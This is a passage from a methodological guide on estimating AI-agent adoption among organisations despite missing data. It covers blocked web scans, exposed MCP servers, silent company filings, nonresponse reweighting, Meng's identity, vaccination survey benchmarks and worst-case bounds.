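The study shows that a scan can miss the trait it is counting, but the 45% figure should not be applied to AI. Fingerprinting is one bot-detection technique, and Gundelach and colleagues found that Cloudflare's detection scripts covered all eight categories of fingerprinting they tracked. Sites that block crawlers are therefore especially likely to be fingerprinting sites. Blocking a scanner has no such direct link to using AI agents, although logins would hide both fingerprinting and AI agents.

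The indirect links between blocking and AI use run in both directions. Cloudflare's share of the address records that Gundelach and colleagues looked up rises from 14.5% for the 1,000 most popular sites to 37.6% for the top million, and its free plan has bot detection switched on by default. Small organisations on that plan may be blocked more often than large ones, and small organisations use AI less, so their absence would make the headline rate too high. Blocking by banks would make it too low, as in the earlier example. Without better evidence, the auditor should treat a blocked organisation's AI use as unknown.

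The auditor can at least record which company delivers each site on the target list, including sites that block the scan, by looking up the domains' public address records. Gundelach and colleagues identified the companies behind most of a million domains this way, without visiting the sites. This suggests that researchers can know the provider before crawling, although Gundelach and colleagues argue that they cannot and so cannot correct for it by sampling. The auditor can then use the provider as one more known characteristic for reweighting, but this would not correct for differences in AI use among one provider's customers.

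### Refusals of AI agents

An auditor may also use AI agents to collect evidence, but websites refuse them more often than ordinary browsers. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) requested pages from popular sites under the names that AI companies' software uses, and compared the responses with those an ordinary browser received. Between 18% and 28% of sites refused, depending on the name, compared with 0.5% for a second ordinary browser. Rates were lower on the two other networks the researchers tested, so an auditor cannot rely on another scan's figure for the share of sites missed.

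A refusal of this sort is poor evidence about the organisation's own use of AI. A newspaper that keeps AI companies from copying its articles may use AI throughout its newsroom. The site's provider often enforces the refusal, sometimes by default. Cloudflare and Akamai deliver 49% of the sites in the study but accounted for 75% of the refusals. The auditor has to record the response each site gave, because refusals often don't match robots.txt, the file where site owners list the automated visitors they don't want. Of the refusals of agents that fetch pages for a user, 88% came from sites whose file did not exclude those agents.

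Chen and colleagues also measured what happens when sites drop out of a study. Their first sweep produced a complete set of visits for 4,705 sites, but a second sweep a few days later did so for only 3,889 of them. Of the 816 that dropped out, 48% had refused AI agents. Among all 4,705 sites, the rate was 32% even on the broadest measure, which counts any site that refused at least one AI name. If the 48% uses the same measure, the rate among the remaining 3,889 was 29%, so the dropouts alone lowered it by three points. Sites that refused AI agents were more likely to drop out, so these data were missing not at random (MNAR).

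### Agents that leave no public trace

An audit can look for the software that connects AI agents to other systems. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a common standard for these connections. An MCP server is a program that gives an agent access to tools or data, such as a company's customer records. Some MCP servers run on the user's own computer, where outsiders cannot detect them. Others run on a network, and scans can find those exposed to the public internet.

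Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, took 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected systems and confirmed 7,973 live servers. They checked a random sample of 100 and found one mistake. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, combined eleven sources, concluded that no single one was adequate, and confirmed 640 servers in July 2026. Padilla also cites a count by Censys, a company that scans the internet, of more than 21,000 public endpoints by May. The largest count is about 33 times the smallest. The three counts started from different addresses and differed in how strictly they confirmed each server, so the gap does not show that Padilla missed 97% of servers, and none of the counts can serve as the full list against which to measure the others.

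Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one run, 41.6% had disappeared three days later. An organisation whose server disappears between scans may have stopped using agents or moved a test to another address. A single failed visit is therefore weak evidence for any entry except "unreachable".

Matching servers to organisations is harder still. Developers often put MCP servers on hosting platforms that issue addresses under the platform's own name, so the address doesn't show who runs the server. And a company can let other people's agents use its services through a public server without running any agents itself.

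The most important servers are probably the least visible. Zhou and colleagues randomly sampled servers that anyone could use without logging in, and most were tests or demonstrations. One gave access to more than 5,000 real customer records because its owner had meant it to be internal but left it open by mistake. If production servers are usually internal, a scan finds them mainly when someone exposes them by accident. An auditor should treat a confirmed server that can be traced to an organisation as evidence to follow up, and record a search that finds none as "not visible from outside".

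Cloudflare's scan of how well websites cater for agents is even easier to misread. *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?* (Jesus and Morrison) covers the 200,000 most visited domains, after filtering out categories such as redirects and advertising servers. About 4% of sites could serve their pages in a simplified format for agents. Fewer than 15 published either of two newer files, one describing an MCP server and the other listing the site's programming interfaces. These figures count sites that have adopted standards to help visiting agents, and one of the two files is still a draft proposal. Nine of the 50 banks that Evident tracks had publicly disclosed using agents, so "fewer than 15 in 200,000" is not an estimate of how many organisations use them.

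### Silence in US company filings

Auditors who read documents avoid the problem of blocking, but they have to interpret what the documents leave out. Yu and colleagues scored the 2025 annual reports of S&P 500 firms on five levels.

| Level of AI adoption in 2025 | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Deep integration | 11.4% |
| Used in production | 10.0% |
| Pilot phase | 45.2% |
| Exploration | 15.3% |
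| No mention | 18.1% |

The headline rate of 21% is the sum of the top two rows. "No mention" also includes firms that discuss AI only as a risk or as something their competitors do. For example, the insurer Everest received this score for 2024 because its report discussed AI only as a possible source of regulatory costs.

To see how much the rate depends on these firms, the auditor can code them as silent and treat their AI use as unknown. If none of them had AI in production, the rate would stay at 21%. If all of them did, it would be 21 + 18, or 39%. From the data alone, the rate could therefore be anywhere from 21% to 39%. The 26% calculated earlier by leaving out the silent firms lies within this range. A later section shows how to calculate such bounds in general.

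Some firms' scores suggest that a firm may use AI without mentioning it. Tyson Foods scored 4, the level for AI in production, in 2023 and then 1, "no mention", in 2024 and 2025. Carrier, which makes heating and cooling equipment, scored 3 in every year from 2020 to 2023 and then 1 in 2024 and 2025. These firms may have stopped using AI, but it seems more likely that they stopped writing about it, or that the language model scored similar passages differently.

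Other firms' scores rose suddenly. Verizon scored 1 in every year up to 2023 and 4 in 2024, and the cruise operator Carnival made the same jump a year later. Large companies rarely go from no AI work to AI in production within twelve months, so both were probably working on AI while their reports didn't mention it.

Apple and Netflix scored 1, or "no mention", in all ten years. Yu and colleagues think Apple's score fits its reputation for lagging behind other technology giants. But they also mention the AI features it presented at its developer conference in June 2025, so its score for that year cannot mean that it had no AI. Netflix is well known for using machine learning to recommend films. Neither example proves that the firm belongs in the top two levels, which require evidence of financial results or of AI's central role in the business.

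### The case for reading silence as no use

Yu and colleagues can reasonably defend counting silent firms as non-users. They set out to measure AI embedded in a company's business, and a company whose finances depended on AI would find it hard to leave that out of a report to investors. It would also have little reason to omit it. Yu and colleagues mention the shoe company Allbirds, whose share price rose by more than 600% after it announced it would rename itself NewBird AI.

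The pattern of silence fits this reading. None of the software firms were silent in 2025, compared with about half of the energy firms and utilities. The scores also agree with the survey and spending data described earlier, which gives some further support. The share of firms reporting no AI activity of their own fell from 68.5% in 2021 to 18.1% in 2025, so silence, which meant little in 2021, is now better evidence.

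The true rate for AI in production is therefore probably much closer to 21% than to 39%. If one in ten silent firms had reached that level, the rate would be 23%. This argument is weaker for lower thresholds. About 67% of firms scored 3 or more, meaning they had AI in at least one product or process. The silent firms could raise that share to as much as 85%. Silence is weak evidence that a firm falls below this threshold, because a firm can easily run a customer-service chatbot without needing to tell investors.

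### Missing and silent reports in the UK

An audit can miss a company because its annual report is unavailable, as well as because the report doesn't mention AI. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used a language model to classify passages about AI in 9,821 reports that UK-listed companies published between 2020 and early 2026. Their main data provider covered about 95% of the FTSE 350, an index of large companies, but only about 28% of AIM, the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller ones. They filled some of the gaps from Companies House, the official register, but 107 of the 1,469 companies still had no usable report in any year. These companies belong under "unreachable".

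The remaining 1,362 companies are 93% of the list, but that counts any company with at least one report in the whole period. For 2025 alone, Jaworski and Sutton had reports from 884 companies, or 60%. This probably understates coverage for that year, because some of the others may have left the market by then. An auditor who wants a rate for 2025 should start from the companies listed that year rather than use the 93%.

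Here the missing documents probably raise the rate. In 2025, 83% of FTSE 350 reports mentioned AI, compared with 37% of AIM reports. If the missing reports come mostly from AIM, the collection over-represents companies that write about AI.

It is less clear whether those companies also use more AI. AIM companies face lighter reporting rules, and the UK Corporate Governance Code does not apply to them. An AIM report that doesn't mention AI is therefore weaker evidence that the company doesn't use it than a FTSE 350 report with the same omission. The auditor should record the company's market along with the code for how it was missed.

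Jaworski and Sutton note that a company that writes little about AI may not have recognised its importance, may have chosen not to disclose it, or may not have any AI that matters to the business. They conclude that the text alone cannot distinguish these cases. It helps to separate companies that never mention AI from those that mention it without reporting any use of their own, because a company that discusses the risks of AI, for example, has at least considered the subject and had an opportunity to report its own use. Among the 884 companies in 2025, about 47% reported adopting AI, 19% mentioned it without reporting adoption and 34% did not mention it.

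The search can create false zeros. Jaworski and Sutton classified only passages that contained a term from a fixed list, such as "machine learning" or the name of an AI product. "Automation" and "data analytics" did not qualify. A company that wrote only about its "intelligent systems" would appear not to mention AI.

Their validation does not cover this error, because all 474 passages that a human annotator labelled had already passed the keyword filter. Among those passages, the model found 97% of the ones that described adoption. But only 57% of the passages it labelled as adoption really were, so its positive labels need checking too. They did not estimate whether missed adoption or false positives were the larger error.

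### Vendor records

A vendor's customer records are excellent evidence that an organisation uses AI, but almost no evidence that it doesn't. To keep known AI users out of the group of "non-adopters" described earlier, Chatterji and colleagues removed companies that appeared in OpenAI's records as customers of its other products. They could not remove the customers of OpenAI's competitors.

Suppose one vendor supplies agents to 56 of the 140 organisations that use them in the invented audit. An auditor who had only that vendor's records and counted every unmatched organisation as a non-user would report that 56 of the 500 organisations, or 11%, use agents. The other 84 users would be false zeros. The correct entry for all 444 unmatched organisations is "not visible from outside" until another vendor's records or a different source provides data on them.

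False zeros can also make differences between users and non-users look smaller. Suppose that 60% of the organisations that use agents are large, whichever vendor they buy from, and that 20% of the non-users are. The vendor's customers would then be 60% large. The supposed non-users would consist of 84 users and 360 real non-users, and 28% of them would be large. The gap would appear to be 32 points instead of 40. Chatterji and colleagues note that unmatched AI users could similarly shrink the differences between adopters and non-adopters in their own comparison.

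Their figures are also unsuitable for calculating an adoption rate. The 417 tickers they report with ChatGPT Enterprise usage are a random sample of the customers they could match, because OpenAI did not want to reveal how many customers it has. Combining the 417 with the 11,784 non-adopters they report would give a rate of 3.4%, but the numerator would be an unknown fraction of the customers.

### Organisations the auditor leaves out

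The last code, "excluded", is for organisations that belong to the population but that the auditor chose not to measure because it was inconvenient. These should stay on the target list and count as missed. The auditor should remove organisations outside the population from the list. Jaworski and Sutton removed 191 companies incorporated outside the UK, which cannot bias a rate for UK-incorporated companies.

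Some exclusions that suit a research study would damage an audit. Chatterji and colleagues matched 534 public-company tickers to ChatGPT Enterprise usage, then dropped 117 of them (22%) because the usage did not overlap with the financial data. In 67 of those cases, recorded usage began after the last available financial year. This exclusion makes sense when comparing AI use with company finances, but in an audit it would remove 117 known users, with recent adopters the most affected.

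Filtering out web addresses can also remove the organisations behind them from an audit. Cloudflare's filter dropped advertising servers because agents have no reason to visit them, but the companies that run those servers may use a lot of AI. An auditor who builds a target list from domains should filter out such addresses, then check that each company still has another address on the list.

In the invented audit, the five excluded organisations publish only in languages that the auditor cannot read. Taking them off the list would raise the audit's coverage from 80% to 400 out of 495, or 81%, without any new readings. If the auditor also removed the other 95 missed organisations, coverage would reach 100% and the headline rate would still be 20%.

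## Comparing missed with measured organisations and reweighting

The auditor doesn't know whether the 100 missed organisations use AI agents, but can use registers, job boards and public address records to find each one's sector, size and age, whether it advertises for AI engineers and which company hosts its website. In the first correction, the auditor uses these facts to compare the missed organisations with the measured ones, then counts some measured organisations more heavily so that the measured group resembles the whole target list.

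### Comparing the two groups

The comparison needs facts that the auditor can collect in the same way for every organisation on the list. If the auditor took job adverts from the organisations' own careers pages instead of a job board, for example, the 30 organisations that blocked the scanner would appear to have no vacancies.

Suppose the auditor of the 500 organisations collects five characteristics.

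| Characteristic | Measured organisations (400) | Missed organisations (100) |
|---|---|---|
| In technology or finance | 50 (12.5%) | 50 (50%) |
| Advertises for AI engineers | 75 (19%) | 55 (55%) |
| Has 10,000 workers | 8 (2%) | 12 (12%) |
| Website behind a provider that blocks many scanners | 80 (20%) | 44 (44%) |
| Founded since 2015 | 96 (24%) | 25 (25%) |

The missed organisations are four times as likely as the measured ones to be in technology or finance, and nearly three times as likely to advertise for AI engineers. Such organisations use agents more than others do, so the auditor has good reason to think the 20% headline rate is too low.

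The auditor would have learned much less if the table had shown that the missed and measured organisations matched on all five characteristics. The two groups could still differ in AI use, which the auditor doesn't know for the missed organisations.

### Reweighting by group

*Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?* (Little and Vartivarian, 2005) describes the most common adjustment for missing survey respondents. To apply it to an audit, the auditor sorts every organisation on the list into groups, then gives each measured organisation a weight equal to the number listed in its group divided by the number measured in that group. The reweighted rate is the total weight of the measured organisations that use AI divided by the total weight of all measured organisations.

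| Group | On the list | Measured | Weight | Measured users | Weighted users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology and finance | 100 | 50 | 2 | 30 | 60 |
| Other sectors | 400 | 350 | 1.143 | 50 | 57.1 |
| All | 500 | 400 | | 80 | 117.1 |

The weights add up to 500, so the reweighted rate is 117.1 out of 500, or 23.4%. Each measured technology or finance organisation represents itself and one missed organisation, while each measured organisation in the other sectors represents itself and a seventh of a missed one.

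Reweighting moves the estimate from 20% towards the true rate of 28%, but less than halfway. It assumes that the missed organisations in each sector use agents at the same rate as the measured ones, which is 60% in technology and finance and 14% elsewhere. This is the missing-at-random assumption, with sector as the only known characteristic.

### Reweighting by the chance of being measured

Splitting organisations by ten sectors, five size bands and two answers on job adverts makes 100 groups, and an audit with 400 readings would leave many of them nearly empty. Inverse probability weighting avoids this by estimating each organisation's chance of being measured.

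The auditor first marks all 500 organisations as measured or missed. A statistical model, usually a logistic regression, then estimates each organisation's probability of being measured from its known characteristics. Each measured organisation's weight is one divided by its probability, and the auditor calculates the weighted rate as before. With sector as the only characteristic, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.875, the weights are 2 and 1.143, and the weighted rate is again 23.4%.

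The two methods give different weights when the auditor adds more characteristics. A simple regression doesn't need a separate group for every combination because it assumes, for example, that being large changes the odds of being measured by the same factor in every sector. If large banks are hard to scan but large retailers are easy, that assumption is false and the weights will be wrong.

The method works because each organisation counts as one on average, just as it would in a complete audit. For example, an organisation with a 50% chance of being measured counts as two if the audit measures it and as zero if not. Lecture notes from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) prove the general result for data missing at random. *On weighting approaches for missing data* (2013) describes the reweighted sample as a "pseudo-population" made of weighted copies of the complete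 cases.

The proof assumes that the weights use each organisation's true chance of being measured. In technology and finance, the audit measured 30 of the 75 organisations that use agents (40%) and 20 of the 25 that don't (80%). Weights of 2.5 for users and 1.25 for non-users would therefore recover the full counts of 75 and 25. But the auditor's records show only that the audit measured half the sector, so the auditor gives every measured organisation a weight of 2.

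An auditor can also fill in the missing readings from a model of AI use. Seaman and White, reviewing weighting in epidemiology, note that multiple imputation, which fills in the missing values repeatedly, is generally more precise than weighting, but that weighting is sometimes preferable. One reason, given by Seaman and Vansteelandt (2018) in *Introduction to Double Robust Methods for Incomplete Data*, is that imputation can extrapolate far beyond the data in ways that are hard to notice. The double robust methods they describe combine a model of who is missing with a model of the outcome, and need only one of the two to be right. Both models still assume that the data are missing at random.

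### Which characteristics help

When the auditor reweights on a single yes-or-no characteristic, a short formula gives the change in the rate:

change = (share of the list − share of the measured) × (rate with it − rate without it)

The two shares are the proportions of organisations that have the characteristic, and the two rates measure AI use among measured organisations with and without it. For sector, the change is (0.20 − 0.125) × (0.60 − 0.143), or 3.4 percentage points. Reweighting doesn't change the rate if the characteristic doesn't predict being missed, which makes the first bracket zero, or doesn't predict AI use, which makes the second zero.

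| Characteristic | Share of the list | Share of the measured | Measured rate with it | Measured rate without it | Reweighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In technology or finance | 20% | 12.5% | 60% | 14% | 23.4% |
| Advertises for AI engineers | 26% | 19% | 53% | 12% | 23.0% |
| Has 10,000 workers | 4% | 2% | 100% | 18% | 21.6% |
| Provider blocks many scanners | 25% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20.0% |
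| Founded since 2015 | 24% | 24% | 31% | 16% | 20.0% |

The website's provider strongly predicts whether an organisation is missed, but it is useless for reweighting because the measured organisations with that provider use agents no more than the rest. An organisation's age predicts agent use but not whether it is missed.

Little and Vartivarian show that weighting on either kind of characteristic doesn't reduce the bias. Weighting on something like the provider also makes the estimate noisier, while weighting on something like age tends to make it steadier. They therefore advise choosing characteristics mainly for how well they predict the outcome. An auditor might be tempted to choose those that best predict who was missed, because the data on that are complete and a model of them is easy to build and score.

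Combining two useful characteristics does better than either alone.

| Group | On the list | Measured | Weight | Measured users | Weighted users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology and finance, advertises | 60 | 25 | 2.4 | 20 | 48 |
| Technology and finance, does not | 40 | 25 | 1.6 | 10 | 16 |
| Other sectors, advertises | 70 | 50 | 1.4 | 20 | 28 |
| Other sectors, does not | 330 | 300 | 1.1 | 30 | 33 |
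| All | 500 | 400 | | 80 | 125 |

The rate is now 125 out of 500, or 25%. The job adverts helped because, within each sector, organisations that advertise for AI engineers are more likely both to use agents and to be missing.

Reweighting can also increase the error, as Little and Vartivarian point out. In the variant of the invented audit where only five of the 100 missed organisations use agents, the true rate is 17%. The auditor's records are unchanged, so reweighting by sector still gives 23.4%, which raises the error from three points to more than six.

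### Small groups and large weights

Using more characteristics makes the groups smaller, and small groups produce large weights. Suppose the auditor puts stock exchanges in their own group, and the audit measured only one of the 12 on the list. That exchange gets a weight of 12, so whether it uses agents changes the overall rate by 2.4 points, about ten times the effect of an ordinary reading.

A group with no measured organisations can't be given a weight. In simulations with ten groups, Little and Vartivarian had to discard more than 100 samples in each setting where group membership strongly predicted who responded, because a group had no respondents. They note that in practice an analyst would probably merge such groups with others. In the audit, that would mean putting the stock exchanges back with the banks, which is reasonable only if the two use agents at similar rates.

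Another remedy is truncation, which sets a maximum weight. Capping the exchange's weight at 5 cuts its possible effect on the rate to about one point, but the 12 exchanges then count as only 5, so some of the original bias returns. The auditor should choose the cap before seeing how it changes the rate.

An auditor can also decide in advance when not to reweight. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) sets such a rule for correcting surveys in which language models stand in for consumers. Its procedure gave no corrected estimate when some kinds of people had too small a chance of responding, which happened in 99 of 12,000 attempts in one set of tests.

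Uneven weights increase the variance of an estimate by a fraction roughly equal to the squared coefficient of variation of the weights (their variance divided by the square of their mean), according to a formula from the statistician Leslie Kish. This fraction is 0.051 for the two sector weights, so the 400 readings are about as precise as 380 equally weighted ones. Little and Vartivarian caution that the formula is a good guide only if the groups differ little in the outcome.

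Auditors sometimes report the 380 as an "effective sample size", which is easy to misread because, as *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* points out, Kish's figure covers the noise that weights add but not any remaining selection bias. After reweighting by sector, the estimate is still 4.6 points too low, the typical error of a random sample of about 80 from the 500. Before reweighting, the equivalent sample was about 30.

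### The part that weighting leaves behind

Those 4.6 points correspond to 23 organisations. The sector weights imply 30 agent users among the missed technology and finance organisations, but there are actually 45. They imply seven among the missed organisations in other sectors, where there are 15. This remaining error arises because the data are missing not at random (MNAR).

Testing the weights on measured organisations can't show whether the missed ones differ from them. An auditor could hide the readings of 80 of the 400 measured organisations, chosen at random, and estimate their rate of agent use from the other 320. The estimate could closely match the hidden readings whether or not the missed organisations are like the measured ones, because the test includes only organisations that the audit could measure.

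Tigre and Souto tested a double robust correction that uses a language model's predictions as extra information. They simulated the nonresponse, so they knew the missing answers. When the chance of responding depended only on known characteristics, the bias stayed below 0.03 as long as one of the method's two models was right. The 95% confidence intervals were somewhat too narrow, and in some settings contained the truth only 88% of the time. When the chance of responding depended on the answer itself, which violates the method's assumption, the bias was about 0.233 and the intervals contained the truth in at most 0.2% of runs. This bias can't be detected from the intervals, because they are calculated from the same incomplete data as the estimate.

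### Measuring more organisations

Raising coverage is an alternative to reweighting, but its value depends on which organisations the auditor adds. Suppose the auditor has time to measure 50 more, which would bring coverage to 90%. If they choose the 50 missed organisations outside technology and finance, the headline rate becomes 95 out of 450, or 21.1%, which is still almost seven points too low. If they choose the 50 in technology and finance, the headline rate becomes 125 out of 450, or 27.8%, which is almost exactly right.

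The 59 survey studies that Groves and Peytcheva compiled in 2008 show the same pattern. An auditor should therefore spend extra effort where the missing users are likely to be, rather than where the next reading is easiest to get.

### Meng's identity, step by step

Meng's formula, given earlier as a product of three terms, shows why coverage is a poor guide to how large the error is. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, says the work began with a government agency's question about whether to trust a 5% survey sample or administrative records covering 80% of the population.

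The derivation assigns each organisation a 1 if the audit measured it and a 0 if not, and a second 1 or 0 for whether it uses agents. The product of the two marks averages 80/500, or 0.16, because 80 of the 500 organisations were measured and use agents. If being measured were unrelated to using agents, the average would be the share measured times the true rate, 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.224. The difference, −0.064, is the covariance between being measured and using agents. Dividing it by the share measured gives −0.08, the error in the headline rate.

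A covariance equals the correlation times the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of the "measured" mark is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4 and that of agent use is √(0.28 × 0.72) = 0.449, so the correlation is −0.064 / (0.4 × 0.449) = −0.356. Dividing 0.4 by the share measured, *f* = 0.8, gives 0.5, which equals √((1 − *f*) / *f*). The error is therefore −0.356 × 0.5 × 0.449 = −0.08. The derivation assumes nothing about why organisations are missing, but it requires the recorded readings to be correct.

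Meng also gives a version for weighted averages. With the sector weights, the correlation is about −0.18, so reweighting removed roughly half of the link between using agents and being missed.

Much smaller correlations can make estimates for large populations very inaccurate. Meng estimated a correlation of only −0.005 between saying one would vote for Donald Trump in 2016 and being in a large election survey. With that correlation, a survey of 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. The invented audit's correlation is about 70 times larger, and its results are usable only because it measured four fifths of a short list of organisations.

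The auditor can't calculate the correlation, because it depends on the AI use of the missed organisations. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* makes the same point about surveys, where the respondents' answers alone are not enough to estimate it. Researchers can calculate it only when they have a trustworthy outside count.

### Three surveys of US vaccination

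The US vaccination campaign of 2021 provided such a count. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, compared three online surveys with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) count of adults who had received a first dose.

| Survey | Typical size | Recruitment | Main weighting characteristics | Overstatement, mid-May 2021 |
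|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | Panel recruited by post from a list of addresses | Age, gender, race, education, income, region, party | 4 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per wave | Texts and emails to households | Age, sex, state, race, education, household size | 14 points |
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 per week | Invitations to active Facebook users | Age, gender, state and other attributes chosen by Facebook | 17 points |

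The smallest survey's confidence intervals contained the official vaccination figure in 10 of its 11 waves. For the largest, Bradley and colleagues calculated that 250,000 weekly answers were equivalent to fewer than 10 from a simple random sample in April 2021. The missing people were less likely to be vaccinated than those who replied, so the error was an overestimate, whereas an audit that misses heavy AI users would underestimate AI use.

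Part of the Facebook survey's error came from characteristics its weights left out, such as education. Adults with no more than a high-school education made up 21% of its weighted sample but 39% of the adult population, and they were less likely to be vaccinated than college graduates. The Census survey weighted on education and race, and its weighted sample matched the population almost perfectly on both, but it still overstated vaccine uptake by 14 percentage points.

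Bradley and colleagues then reweighted one March wave of the Axios–Ipsos survey on age and gender only. Its error grew by one point, leaving it two points too high, while the Facebook survey was 11 points too high in the same period. Most of the difference must therefore have come from recruitment. Ipsos had recruited people by post and had supplied internet access and tablets to panel members who had none at home. An auditor can do the equivalent by obtaining readings from organisations that a web scan can't reach.

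A small survey isn't automatically better, though. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two also missed the official figure.

The designers of the Facebook survey disputed part of this criticism. In *Big data, big problems*, a reply to an earlier version of the paper, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) agreed that the survey overstated vaccination, but said they had built it to spot trends and compare places. They calculated that ranking the 50 states as accurately as their survey did would have taken a random sample of nearly 4,000 people in late March and 15,000 to 20,000 a week by the summer. By early May, the rank correlation between the survey's state figures and the official ones had reached 0.8.

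Bradley and colleagues found almost the same rank correlation for May, so the two sides agree that a survey can get the level badly wrong and the order mostly right. An audit's ranking of sectors by AI use may likewise be more trustworthy than its headline rate. The two sides disagreed about change over time. Bradley and colleagues found that both large surveys overstated the speed of vaccination, because their errors grew as more people were vaccinated. An audit could instead understate growth, as well as the level, if agents spread fastest among the organisations it can't see.

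Reinhart and Tibshirani also objected that Meng's correlation, when calculated from a benchmark, includes the effect of wrong answers as well as missing people. Bradley and colleagues accept that it then becomes a general index of data quality rather than a true correlation. The objection matters for AI audits, which have many false zeros and false positives. If an audit's rate were ten points below a reliable count, the gap would be the sum of the errors from misclassified and missing organisations, and reweighting can address only the error from missing ones.

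### Payment records as a benchmark for AI

The simplest way to use an official count is to weight a survey so that its result matches the count. According to Bradley and colleagues, one COVID-19 survey panel has weighted its results to the CDC's figures since June 2021, so its error on vaccine uptake is zero by design. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* makes the same point about a US election poll whose weights for voters included the 2024 result. Such weights remove the poll's bias on the vote, but they can be calculated only after the election.

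No agency counts organisations using AI the way the CDC counted vaccine doses. The Census Bureau's business survey is one imperfect substitute, with its own nonresponse problem. Another is the AI Index from Ramp, the corporate card company. The index draws on more than 85,000 US businesses and counts a business as an adopter in any month when it pays for an AI product or service (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*).

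Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) put AI adoption at 50.4% in March 2026, compared with a government estimate of 18.9%. Benaich reports that Ramp's index had reached 55.9% by September.

The difference in definitions makes this gap harder to explain. Paying for AI is mostly a narrower condition than using it, because a business can use free tools. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* acknowledges that the index probably undercounts businesses that get Google's Gemini free with their Workspace plans. If Ramp's customers were typical, the index should therefore be no higher than the Census rate, apart from subscriptions that nobody uses, but it was more than two and a half times as high.

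Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, had long blamed the Census Bureau for the gap between its AI adoption rate and Ramp's, and he was partly right. The Bureau's own interviews found businesses that answered no and then described using AI for hiring or accounting. But the Bureau's new question raised its rate to only about 18%, when Ramp's index stood at 46.6%. Some of the remaining 29 points may be small uses that a survey respondent forgets or doesn't know about, such as one employee's chatbot subscription. Much of the gap is probably due to selection, because the index covers only businesses that chose Ramp, and companies that move their spending to a newer financial platform are likely to try AI sooner than average.

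The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presents the September figure as showing that "more than half of all businesses" paid for AI, but the index supports this claim only for Ramp's customers. An auditor who reweighted an audit of all businesses to match 55.9% would replace one selection bias with another in the opposite direction.

JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI Use by Small Businesses* also measures adoption from payments, but its customer base differs from Ramp's. It counts any small business that has ever paid for an AI service as an adopter, even if the business has since stopped. Businesses that started in 2025 took six months to reach an adoption rate of 10%, and older cohorts took much longer. The measure leaves out free tools, software that businesses build themselves and AI features inside other products. Even with a generous cumulative definition,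 these rates are far below Ramp's, which suggests that the choice of customers matters a great deal. The difference between cohorts also suggests that a business's age is worth including among the characteristics for reweighting.

Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* has since announced breakdowns of the index by state, sector, business size and funding background. An auditor could use the first three to reweight the index to the national mix of businesses before comparing it with an audit. This would correct for Ramp having too many software companies, for example, but not for those companies being keener on AI than other software companies. The same update changed the method and shifted the focus to spending per employee, so an auditor comparing two dates should check that both figures use the same version.

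The index is more useful for checking the order of sectors than for setting the level, as in the comparison by Yu and colleagues described earlier. Agreement between the audit and the index is weak evidence if both miss the same organisations. For example, a bank that builds its own agents on its own servers may leave no trace of them on a public website and make no payment for them on a Ramp card.

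### Usage logs from AI platforms

AI companies' usage logs have a similar problem, because a platform's users are not a cross-section of the workforce. Computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of US employment but produce 32% of conversations in the consumer version of Anthropic's Claude and 52% in its enterprise version. Economists use these logs to score how exposed each occupation is to AI, meaning how far AI could do or assist with its tasks, and then test whether employment changed more in the exposed occupations. *Who Uses AI?* measures how much the skewed user base matters.

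The paper used the same statistical design, employment data and ratings of what AI can do throughout, and changed only the source of the usage data. Across ten versions, drawn from several releases of Claude data and from Microsoft Copilot, the estimated effect of AI exposure on employment varied by a factor of 1.9. Switching from consumer to enterprise Claude data reversed the sign of the effect in every release that allowed the comparison, although the company and its method for classifying conversations were the same.

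Reweighting the logs so that each occupation counted in proportion to its share of the workforce shrank the estimated effect by 93% for Claude, making it statistically indistinguishable from zero. For Copilot, whose users are closer to the overall workforce, the effect shrank by 42% and remained statistically significant. In a hypothetical ten-billion-dollar retraining programme, ranking occupations by platform data would send 39% of the money to occupations that didn't count as exposed after reweighting.

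These weights don't correct for selection within occupations. The authors assume that this selection runs in the same direction as selection between occupations, and treat the original and reweighted estimates as the two ends of a range for the true effect.

An auditor shouldn't copy that last step for an adoption rate. In the invented audit, selection does run the same way within sectors as between them, since heavy users are more likely to be missing in both cases. But for a rate, this means that reweighting corrects only part of an error that lies in one direction. The true rate of 28% is therefore above the reweighted estimate of 23.4%, and a range from the unweighted estimate of 20% to the reweighted one would leave it out.

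## Calculating the range of rates the data allow

An auditor can also calculate a range that must contain the true rate, without assuming anything about the missed organisations. If none of the 100 missed organisations in the invented audit uses agents, the rate is 80 out of 500, or 16%. If all of them do, it is 180 out of 500, or 36%.

These two figures are the worst-case bounds. They follow from the earlier formula, in which the true rate is an average of the measured and missed rates. The measured rate is 20%, the missed share is 0.2, and the missed rate must lie between 0 and 1:

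lowest rate = 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.16

highest rate = 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36

The range is always as wide as the share of people the audit missed, here 20 percentage points. It would shrink to a single figure if the audit measured everyone and run from 0% to 100% if it measured nobody.

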